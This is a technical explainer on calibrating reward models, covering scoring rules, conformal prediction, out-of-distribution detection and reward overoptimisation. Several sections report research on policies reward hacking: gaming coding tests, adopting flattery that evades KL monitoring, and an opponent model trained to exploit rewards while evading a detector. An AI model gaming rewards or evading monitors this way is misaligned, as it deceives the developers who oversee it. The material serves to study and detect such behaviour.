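For a model that predicts intervals, we report coverage on the held-out cases together with the average interval width. Coverage is noisy when there are few held-out cases. With 20 held-out systems and correct 90% intervals, there is a 12% chance that all 20 scores fall inside and a 13% chance that 16 or fewer do, so observed coverage of 80% or 100% is only weak evidence that the intervals are miscalibrated.

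The interval score combines coverage and width by adding the interval's width to a penalty when the true value falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the true value to the nearest endpoint. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster minimises the expected score by giving the true 5th and 95th percentiles.

The interval score is a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states what they believe. The simplest such rule for probabilities is the Brier score, $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a response has a 70% chance of winning, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 50% or 90% gives 0.25.

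ECE isn't a proper score. A forecaster who gave every favourite in the table a 70% chance would have an ECE of 0, which looks better than the reward model's 0.05. If every forecast equals its bin's average, the reward model has a Brier score of 0.2025 and the constant forecaster has 0.21, which is the right order. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, explain how the score splits into three parts:

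$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

Uncertainty is the penalty for always predicting the overall frequency, here 0.21. Resolution is the gain from separating likely cases from unlikely ones, here 0.01125. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, here 0.00375. Fully correcting the calibration would therefore lower the reward model's score only to 0.199.

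The other common choice is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Reward models are usually trained with it. It penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong prediction far more than the Brier score does. Raising the probability of an event that doesn't happen from 99% to 99.99% doubles the log loss, from 4.6 to 9.2, but raises the Brier score only from 0.98 to 1.00. As Dai and colleagues point out, the log loss also includes randomness that no forecaster could remove. Even a perfect forecaster has an average log loss of 0.61 on events that happen 70% of the time, so the score is mainly useful for comparing models on the same cases.

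### A comparison of four uncertainty methods

People never observe a response's true reward, so nobody can count how often it falls inside a reward model's interval. *RewardUQ* gets around this by turning reward intervals into upper and lower bounds on the preference probability and checking those against the labels. Its expected bound calibration error (EBCE) is

$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\max\big(\text{observed frequency in } b - \text{average upper bound in } b,\; 0\big)$$

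If the upper bounds in a bin average 80%, the gap is 0.03 when the responses win 83% of the time and 0 when they win 60% of the time. Each comparison counts in both orders, so the lower bounds give the same result. The EBCE doesn't penalise wide error bars, so bars wide enough to put every upper bound at 100% would get a perfect 0.

The paper therefore ranks methods by a second number. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. With $T$ right and $F$ wrong predictions, of which $C_T$ and $C_F$ are confident, the ranking score is

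$$\text{RS} = \frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

Suppose a reward model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident about 50 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Its ranking score is 0.48. Without error bars, every prediction would count as confident and the model would score 0.40, so useful error bars raise the score. But a model that gets 90 right and has no error bars would score 0.62. The ranking score depends so much on accuracy that a high one is not evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

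The four methods were an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 samples, and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and Skywork models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout needed more computing power, so the researchers tried them only on models of up to 4 billion weights.

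They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a preference data set with about 62,000 training pairs, and also trained on the Skywork data (77,000 pairs) and the Tulu 3 data (273,000). They then tested everything on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The training and test data come from different sources, so this tests some extrapolation.

The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble of heads both leave the language model's features unchanged, and they did much better with Skywork features than with general-purpose ones. On general-purpose models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features. Most earlier studies used general-purpose models, and *RewardUQ*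 concludes that many would have done better with a model already tuned for rewards. Part of Skywork's advantage may be that its 26 million training pairs already covered much of what RewardBench tests.

Increasing model size gave diminishing improvements in the ranking score, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. ECE was mostly below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, although EBCE rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the largest Qwen3 model. An ECE of 0.10 is not small, since a model that predicts 75% whenever the true rate is 65% would have that ECE. The low EBCE is also hard to interpret, because the bounds were the prediction plus or minus 2 standard deviations for the ensemble of heads and dropout but only 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer, and the paper doesn't state the coverage of either.

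The main limit is that the researchers tested the reward models on fixed responses from RewardBench and never trained a policy against them. The results therefore don't show whether the error bars would widen for responses from a policy that had learned to raise these models' scores.

### Errors that differ from prompt to prompt

Errors can be acceptable on average but large on individual prompts. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts. They use "calibrated" in a different sense, to mean that a response's score equals its rank among the original language model's responses to the same prompt, so a response that beats 80% of them should score 0.8. The scores were far from the ranks on most prompts, and the size of the gap varied between prompts.

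Training adds up rewards across prompts. If the scores for one prompt range from 0 to 10 and those for another range from 4 to 5, the first prompt will influence training more, even if people care equally about both.

They fix this by sampling $K$ responses to each training prompt from the original model and replacing each response's reward with the share of those samples that it outscores. With $K = 100$, there is a 95% probability that the estimated share is within 0.14 of the true share for every response to the prompt at once. In tests with an AI judge, policies trained on these shares matched or beat those trained with other leading methods.

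The conversion can't correct a wrong ranking, because it preserves the order of responses except where it creates ties. It also discards the size of the differences, so 100 almost equally good responses still spread out from 0 to 1. Any response with a higher reward than all 100 samples gets exactly 1, however far above them it is. This limits the benefit of an absurdly high reward, but the scale can't distinguish between responses better than the original model's best.

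### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to repair stated probabilities. We divide every difference in reward by one number $T$,

$$p(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\left(\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{T}\right)$$

and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out comparisons. If responses with a two-point lead win 73% of the time instead of the predicted 88%, a temperature of 2 corrects this. The model's favourite never changes.

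A single temperature can't correct overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in another. In the three-bin example, a temperature of 1.7 would lower the top bin from 95% to the correct 85%. But it would also lower the middle bin from 75%, which was correct, to 66%, and the bottom bin from 55% to 53%, further from the true 60%. The ECE would rise from 0.05 to 0.06. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes, could correct all three bins but needs more data.

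Rescaling based only on the stated probability gives the same new probability to every case that shared the old one. The earlier reward model gave a 70% chance to both programming cases, where it was underconfident, and medical cases, where it was overconfident, so no such rescaling can correct both.

### Calibration under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on copies with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. For every method, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

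| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Dropout throughout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated predictions on clean photographs and helped with mild distortion, but the ensemble did much better under strong distortion. On ad-click data, once the inputs had shifted, temperature scaling made the predictions worse than no adjustment. Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from the first five members. The members of these ensembles were trained separately, unlike those of most reward-model ensembles, so the results probably overstate how well adapters on one language model would do.

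In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in process reward models, which read a partly finished solution and estimate the chance that it will end in a correct answer. They measured the true chance by having a language model finish each partial solution many times. They compared results on MATH500, whose problems resemble the reward model's training data, with results on recent exams from AIME, a harder competition. ECE was higher on AIME for five of the six language models that wrote the solutions. In the worst case it rose from 0.11 to 0.51, and the reward model's errors were nearly always too optimistic.

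Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a similar binning method typically failed on AIME. Park and colleagues instead retrained the reward model to predict quantiles of the success rate, using 500 problems from the MATH training set. This lets the correction depend on the problem and the step, not just on the original score. In the worst case, ECE on AIME fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

That improvement is partly an effect of the metric. The language model solves only 14% of AIME problems on a single attempt, and the weakest of the six solves 0.4%, so predicting a very low chance every time would give a low ECE. When the researchers weighted all bins equally instead of by size, the error on AIME after retraining was still between 0.13 and 0.40. The retrained model usually predicted a low chance of success on hard problems, as it should, but its less common high predictions were still unreliable.

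A good result on familiar data is not a safe guide to choosing a calibration method. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested several ways of calibrating a language model's confidence in its own answers. One had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than the model's raw probabilities when it was moved from one set of mathematics problems to another.

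### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction repairs intervals instead of probabilities, and it works with any model. The common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit the model on the training data and leave it fixed.
2. Calculate its absolute error on each of $n$ new calibration cases.
3. Sort the errors and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = (1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, and $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage.
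4. Use the prediction plus or minus that error as the interval for a new case.

Suppose a capability model's errors on nine systems, in log-odds, are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4. For 80% coverage, $k$ is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 0.9. If the model predicts 1.5 for a tenth system, the interval is 0.6 to 2.4, or a success rate of 65% to 92%. For 95% coverage, $k$ rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration cases.

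The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the ten cases is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10, so it has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. This holds even if the model is bad, but its intervals will be wide.

The guarantee holds only on average across cases. The intervals in this example have the same width everywhere, so they could be far too wide for short tasks and too narrow for long ones. To vary the width, we can divide each calibration error by the model's error bar for that case before sorting, then multiply the value we pick from the sorted list by the error bar for the new case. This scales all the error bars by the same factor, so it helps only if their relative sizes were about right.

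Conformal prediction also needs an observed value for each calibration case. Numerical ratings provide this value, but a comparison records only which response won. With comparisons, the method returns a set of possible winners, and when the comparison is close, that set will usually have to contain both responses.

### How policy training breaks the guarantee

Policy training breaks exchangeability because it favours responses that the reward model overrates. Simply picking the highest-scoring response from a sample has the same effect. Suppose the quality of responses and the reward model's errors follow independent standard normal distributions, and each score is the sum of the two. A randomly chosen response's true quality is within 1.64 of its score 90% of the time. If we sample 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score, this falls to about 44%, because that response's score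 is too high by 1.8 on average.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose using conformal intervals in policy training and acknowledge that severe distribution shift during training could make the intervals unreliable. Their experiments compare errors on the responses with the narrowest intervals but don't report coverage.

A milder shift can also undermine calibration. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses a conformal method to decide whether a language model should answer a question or abstain, so that its error rate stays below a target. When the method was calibrated on an easier data set and tested on a harder one, two of the models had error rates several times the target. When the data sets were swapped, the method abstained more often than necessary.

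### Weighting the calibration cases

If we know how the inputs have shifted, we can sometimes correct for it. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) give each calibration case a weight $w(x)$, which is the probability (or density) of its input among new cases divided by its probability (or density) among calibration cases. We then go through the errors from smallest to largest, adding up their weights until they reach a share $1-\alpha$ of the total, instead of counting up to the $k$-th smallest error. The total includes the new case's weight, which we attach to an infinite error.

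They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of similar test cases but only 82.2% after an artificial shift in two of the five inputs. With the correct weights, coverage returned to 90.8%, though it varied more between trials, because a few heavily weighted cases did much of the work. A rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration cases is

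$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The correction works only if the relation between input and outcome stays the same, so it can't account for better training methods that raise scores at a given level of compute. The calibration data must also include every kind of input found in the new cases, so the correction can't be applied to a system with more compute than any tested. Finally, we must know the weights, which are likelihood ratios between the new and calibration inputs. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that correct coverage depends on knowing these ratios exactly or approximating them well, which is hard for inputs with many dimensions.

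In policy training, unusually, the weights can be known exactly. If the calibration responses came from the original language model and the prompts haven't changed, a response's weight is its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original. But the weights become very uneven. In the earlier example, a response rated two points higher became about 55 times more probable relative to the others. If one calibration response in 100 has a weight of 55 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective number of calibration responses is 7.6. A new response with a weight of 55 would account for 26% of the total weight, so its 90% interval would be infinite. An infinite interval is appropriate, since almost none of the calibration data resemble that response, but it is no use for training.

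*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes two versions that don't use this ratio. Localised conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases close to the new input, so the interval width fits local conditions, but it needs some close cases. The other version uses weights fixed in advance, such as higher weights for recent cases. It tolerates gradual drift, but how much coverage it loses depends on how much the heavily weighted cases differ from the new one.

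Fresh labels often work better than weights. In *Pause and Reflect*, recalibrating on only 25 labelled prompts from the new data set brought the error rate back under control in every case, although the models then answered fewer questions. During policy training, developers can similarly have annotators label a sample of the current policy's responses, and repeat this as the policy changes. Forecasters can't do this when predicting the score of a system that hasn't been built, because there are no labels to collect.

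## Detecting inputs the model was not trained for

New labels can restore calibration only if someone notices that the old labels no longer apply. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs unlike the training data, so that people know which predictions to distrust.

### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input, with higher scores for stranger inputs, and flags the input if its score exceeds a threshold. We can set the threshold without any OOD examples by scoring a few thousand held-out familiar inputs and taking the 95th percentile. The detector will then flag about 5% of familiar inputs, which is its false-alarm rate. We can only measure the detection rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, on particular OOD inputs, and it may be 99% for one kind and 5% for another.

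The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Another common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of OOD inputs. Suppose the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2.5 apart. The AUROC is then 0.96, but catching 95% of the OOD inputs still means flagging 20% of the familiar ones.

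Many papers treat familiar inputs, rather than out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, as the positive class. Their "FPR@95" is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as familiar at the threshold where 95% of familiar inputs are accepted.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) shows that a detector can have an AUROC well above chance and still miss most cases at a low false-alarm rate. The paper covers reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A detector trained only on the task description, the agent's tool calls and the terminal output had an AUROC of 0.76, but it caught only 23% of the hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector that also used the agent's written reasoning had an AUROC of 0.95 and caught 83% at the same false-alarm rate.

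### When most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. (With equally wide bell curves, that takes an AUROC of 0.99.) Now run it on 100,000 responses, 1% of which are OOD. It flags 950 of the 1,000 OOD responses and 4,950 of the 99,000 familiar ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are OOD, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of correct alarms is

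$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

To make half the alarms correct in this example, we would have to cut the false-alarm rate to just under 1% without losing any detections.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on the mix of inputs. If policy training pushes half of the responses out of distribution, 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct. The detector then flags 50% of all responses instead of 6%, so the overall alarm rate can be a useful warning even when most individual alarms are not.

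*RH-Detect* (2026) compares language models as detectors of reward hacking. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC, 0.962, and GPT-5 Nano had the lowest, 0.817. At the benchmark's common threshold, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of the honest cases. If 1% of cases were hacks, at most 3% of the cases it flagged would be hacks, even if it caught every one.

The benchmark pools cases from several sources, which can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose one source has 90 hacks and 10 honest cases, another has 10 hacks and 90 honest cases, and a detector gives every case from the first source a score of 0.8 and every case from the second 0.2. It can't tell a hack from an honest case within either source, but its pooled AUROC is 0.90. *RH-Detect* therefore also reports the average of the per-source AUROCs.

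### What the common scores measure

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Output confidence | $1-\max_c p_c(x)$ |
| Energy | $-\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$ |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | $(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$ |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance from $z$ to the $k$-th closest training input |
| Density model | $-\log p(x)$ |
| GP or ensemble | Variance of the prediction |

Here $p_c$ is a classifier's probability for class $c$, $f_c$ is the raw class score it is computed from, and $z$ is the input's feature vector, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ on familiar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these scores measures whether an input came from a different distribution.

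Output confidence does not reliably distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar but ambiguous ones. Li and colleagues tested classifiers on familiar photographs that contain several objects, so more than one label is plausible. Confidence-type scores separated these photographs from out-of-distribution (OOD) images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many OOD inputs also get confident predictions. Across 14 image classifiers, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

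On one text task, more than 95% of the out-of-distribution inputs went unflagged, which is no better than flagging inputs at random. But those inputs used sentences from another source to pose the same task as the training data, so the model may have answered many of them correctly.

Energy depends on the overall level of the class scores, which confidence ignores. Class scores of 5 and 1 give the favoured class a 98% probability, and so do scores of 14 and 10, but the energies are about −5 and −14. The first input has the higher energy, so it is judged less like the training data. This method doesn't carry over to ordinary reward models, because the rewards act as the class scores and are defined only up to an arbitrary constant, which changes the energy.

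Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by the usual spread in that direction. If one feature normally varies by 10 and another by 0.1, a deviation of 1 counts as 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second. Irrelevant features add noise to this distance. For $D$ features that follow a bell curve, the squared distance of a familiar input averages $D$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. With 4,096 features that is 4,096 ± 91, so an input that is six standard deviations off in one feature is hard to detect, because that feature contributes only 36 to the total. With 64 features the squared distance is 64 ± 11, and the same deviation would be noticeable.

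Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed OOD examples to choose them, and combinations chosen for one OOD data set did worse on others. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume that features follow a bell curve, but irrelevant features still affect it. Neither distance can help after feature collapse. For example, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54.

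Density models estimate how probable an input is under the process that produced the training data. Whether the input came from a different process also depends on how probable it is under that process. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and out-of-distribution inputs follow one centred on 2. The correct density for familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally unlikely, and using it to detect out-of-distribution inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong density, centred far to the left, rates larger values as less likely and achieves 0.92, the best possible AUROC in this example.

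A GP's variance works as a score if its kernel is right. In the compute example, the variance with a length scale of 1 is 0.09 at $x = 1.5$ and 1.00 at $x = 5$, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only $x = 5$. With a length scale of 5, the variance at $x = 5$ is 0.36, so the detector accepts that input. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) instead uses the disagreement within an ensemble trained on different splits of the data, which again misses errors the members share.

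Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though OOD inputs are as common as before. In their test of a Bayesian last layer, more training data made detection worse. But the objection applies only to directions the training data cover. In the earlier two-feature example, the feature that responds only to Welsh keeps its full prior variance no matter how many English pairs annotators label.

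### Near, far and invisible shifts

For a reward model trained on English medical questions, source code would be a far shift and veterinary questions would be a near shift. Near shifts are usually harder to detect because the network may not represent the fine details that distinguish these inputs from the training data.

We don't always want to detect a shift. If a scan from a new hospital looks slightly different but the diagnosis is the same, a good model should get it right. Li and colleagues found that detecting shifts can conflict with staying accurate despite them. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a sample of out-of-distribution images, helped it detect most kinds of new object but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

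In all these cases the inputs change, but the relation between input and label can also change. If a regulator withdraws a drug over safety concerns, a response that recommends it goes from good to bad, while its text and any score computed from that text stay the same. No detector that receives only inputs can flag this. Capability models have the same problem when training methods improve. The remedy is to keep collecting labels. With 200 fresh comparisons, the standard error on a reward model's accuracy is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 75% to 65% but not to 73%.

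### Can any detector work in general?

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) studies when a detector's performance approaches the best possible as training data grow. Its results imply that no single algorithm may achieve this in every setting, although it is possible in some restricted settings. One obstacle is that familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can overlap. The best decision in the overlap depends on how common each kind is there, which a detector can't learn from training data without OOD inputs.

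*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) finds that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement that lets the sample size depend on the problem. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every problem in a class. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every OOD input is at least a distance $g$ outside that range. A detector could flag any input further than $1/\sqrt{n}$ from all $n$ training examples. It needs just over 100 examples if $g$ is 0.1 and just over 10,000 if $g$ is 0.01, so a large enough sample exists for any given gap, but no single sample size is enough for all of them.

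Garov and Chaudhuri also think that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice, but Li and colleagues do not. To estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do, they trained a classifier on both familiar and OOD features. Even with the largest image model they tested, more than 5% error remained on a hard data set. Adding an "other" class helped only when its examples were well chosen. When they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", it classified bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.

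Their criticism seems right about detecting whether an input came from a different distribution. But people who use reward models mostly want to know whether the reward is wrong. An unfamiliar response with a correct reward does no harm, and uncertainty may be a decent guide to reward errors even if it doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar inputs.

### Responses that leave the reward model's range

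Reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) calls a response unsupported if it contains a step that the process that generated the training data would never have produced. A reward model picked the better response in 75.9% of supported pairs and 58.1% of unsupported ones, and the share of unsupported responses grew during policy training.

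The clearest success at spotting hacked responses comes from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). They add a small layer to the reward model and train it to discard whatever doesn't help predict preferences. They then fit a Gaussian to the layer's output on responses from before policy training, and measure how far each later response falls from its center, scaled by its spread. They flag a response as hacked if less than 1% of samples from the Gaussian would fall as far away. With 64 features, this means a squared distance above 93. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in policy training and rose sharply as hacking set in.

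Hacked responses appeared as outliers in this layer for four language models and 15 data sets. But GPT-4 labeled the hacked responses using a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the results are little evidence about hacks of an unknown kind. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features didn't reliably indicate hacking.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains the detector against an opponent. The opponent, a language model, learns to earn high rewards from a fixed reward model while evading detection. The detector, a small network, learns to recognise the opponent's exploits from the reward model's features. The researchers then use the detector to reduce rewards during ordinary policy training. Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests in 4% of coding answers before any policy training,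 57% after training without a detector and 18% after training with it. The rate was 36% with a rival method that looks for exploits through ensemble disagreement, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to biases that the reward models share. These figures describe the trained policy, so they don't show what share of exploits the detector caught.

### Why an optimised response can look ordinary

A typical reward is a weighted sum of features, so policy training can raise it just by moving the features in one direction. The smallest shift that raises the reward by $k$ of its usual standard deviations has a Mahalanobis distance of $k$, so a gain of four standard deviations adds only about 16 to the squared distance. That increase is too small to notice against the ordinary variation of 4,096 features but is easier to detect with 64, which may be part of why the small layer helped Miao and colleagues.

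An unusually high reward can be a sign of an input the model was not trained for, but an excellent response can also earn a very high reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking responses that receive an unusually high reward but weak support from independent checks.

Measuring how far the policy has moved from the original model can also miss a hack. Developers usually track the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the original model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little effect on this number. If training raises the share of responses that open with a compliment from 1% to 50% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is 1.6. By comparison, a harmless change of wording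 that contributes 0.02 per word would add 10 over 500 words.

Distance from the training data and disagreement between reward models may even give opposite results. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first trained three policies with different penalties for moving away from the original model, then trained each against an ensemble of three reward models. The policy with the strongest penalty produced the responses closest to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed most about those responses and the measure of hacking was highest. This is weak evidence, because a perfect ordering of only three policies would occur by chance one time in six.

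### What to do with a flagged case

Instead of lowering a flagged response's reward, developers can ignore the prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a reward model that outputs a score and a label for whether the input is in distribution, so that developers can discard the scores of unfamiliar inputs. *Subgoals as Compass* (2026), which trains agents on grid puzzles, gives unfamiliar observations a reward of zero and treats them as unexplored. Zero is a cautious choice if rewards can't be negative, but it could be a high score for a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary.

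Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that a system that abstains when uncertain is safer but can be less helpful, and that a system that asks useful questions is harder to build. Asking a person is the most reliable option for many tasks, but false alarms create a lot of extra work. In the base-rate example, people would have to review 5,900 responses to find 950 OOD ones.

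*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that an inexpensive judge needs calibrated uncertainty so that it can refer cases for further guidance when necessary. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), Xu, Lu and colleagues tested referral to a stronger AI judge, which costs less than a person. They trained a language model with 8 billion weights on 6,766 preference pairs. The model compares two responses directly, which avoids the arbitrary constant that arises when each response gets a separate reward, and it uses SNGP to estimate epistemic uncertainty. When this uncertainty exceeded a threshold, they sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They left aleatoric uncertainty out of the decision because a better judge can do little to settle a comparison in which neither response is clearly preferable.

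The table gives their results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices small errors despite distracting differences in style.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Running time, most uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
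| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending 44% of the pairs to the judge achieved about 70% of the possible gain in just over half the running time. Choosing pairs by uncertainty beat choosing at random by almost 5 percentage points, but uncertain pairs also took the judge longer, so the advantage at equal running time was only about 2 points.

The benefit to a trained policy is less certain. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without referrals and 29.8% when 18% of pairs went to the judge. Referring about the same number at random gave 28.5%. But referring 6% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, lower than with no referrals, even though the judge was more accurate than the reward model. Differences of one or two points may therefore be noise.

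The system also treats the judge's verdict as almost certain whenever the judge prefers one response, so a mistaken verdict affects training as much as a correct one. Xu and colleagues suggest also sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and adding their labels to the reward model's training data. The reward model would then have been trained on similar examples when such responses appear later.

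## Using an uncertain reward model to train or select outputs

A stronger judge or a person can check only some responses. For the rest, the reward model's score determines which response a user sees or what a policy learns to write. Selecting responses by score makes the scores of the selected responses less reliable.

### What choosing the top score does to its error bar

Suppose a language model writes $N$ equally good responses, and a reward model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$. The response with the largest error gets the top score. On average, that score overstates the response's quality by 1.5$s$ when $N$ is 10, 2.5$s$ when $N$ is 100 and 3.2$s$ when $N$ is 1,000.

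Before selection, an interval of ±1.96$s$ around each score had 95% coverage. The interval around the highest of 1,000 scores contains the true quality only if none of the 1,000 errors exceeds 1.96$s$, which has a probability of about 1 in 100 billion.

If quality varies too, we can correct for the choice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a score that equals true quality plus independent Gaussian noise. With both averages at zero,

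$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}} \times \text{score}$$

If the two variances are equal, as in the earlier example of keeping the best of 100 responses, we should halve every score. A Bayesian prediction with the right prior already includes this correction, so choosing the response with the highest prediction doesn't bias that prediction.

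In this formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, independent noise of this kind can't make quality fall as the score rises. A fall must have another cause, such as errors that are much larger for some responses than for others.

For example, suppose 99% of responses are ordinary. Their quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them exactly. The other 1% are odd in a way that the labelled data never covered. They all have a quality of −1, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. If we pick the top score among $n$ responses, we get:

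| n | Chance that the winner is odd | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 12% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 99% | −1.0 |

### Overoptimisation, measured

Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in language models. In place of human judgement, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, which they called the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and used 90% of them to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against these smaller models, either by picking the best of $n$ responses or by training a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

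If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain in gold reward followed

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad \text{policy training}:\; d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-$n$ gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is only about $\log n - 1$, so if the peak came at $n$ = 1,000, the gain would last until about 50 billion samples. Policy training can go much further from the original model, and its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

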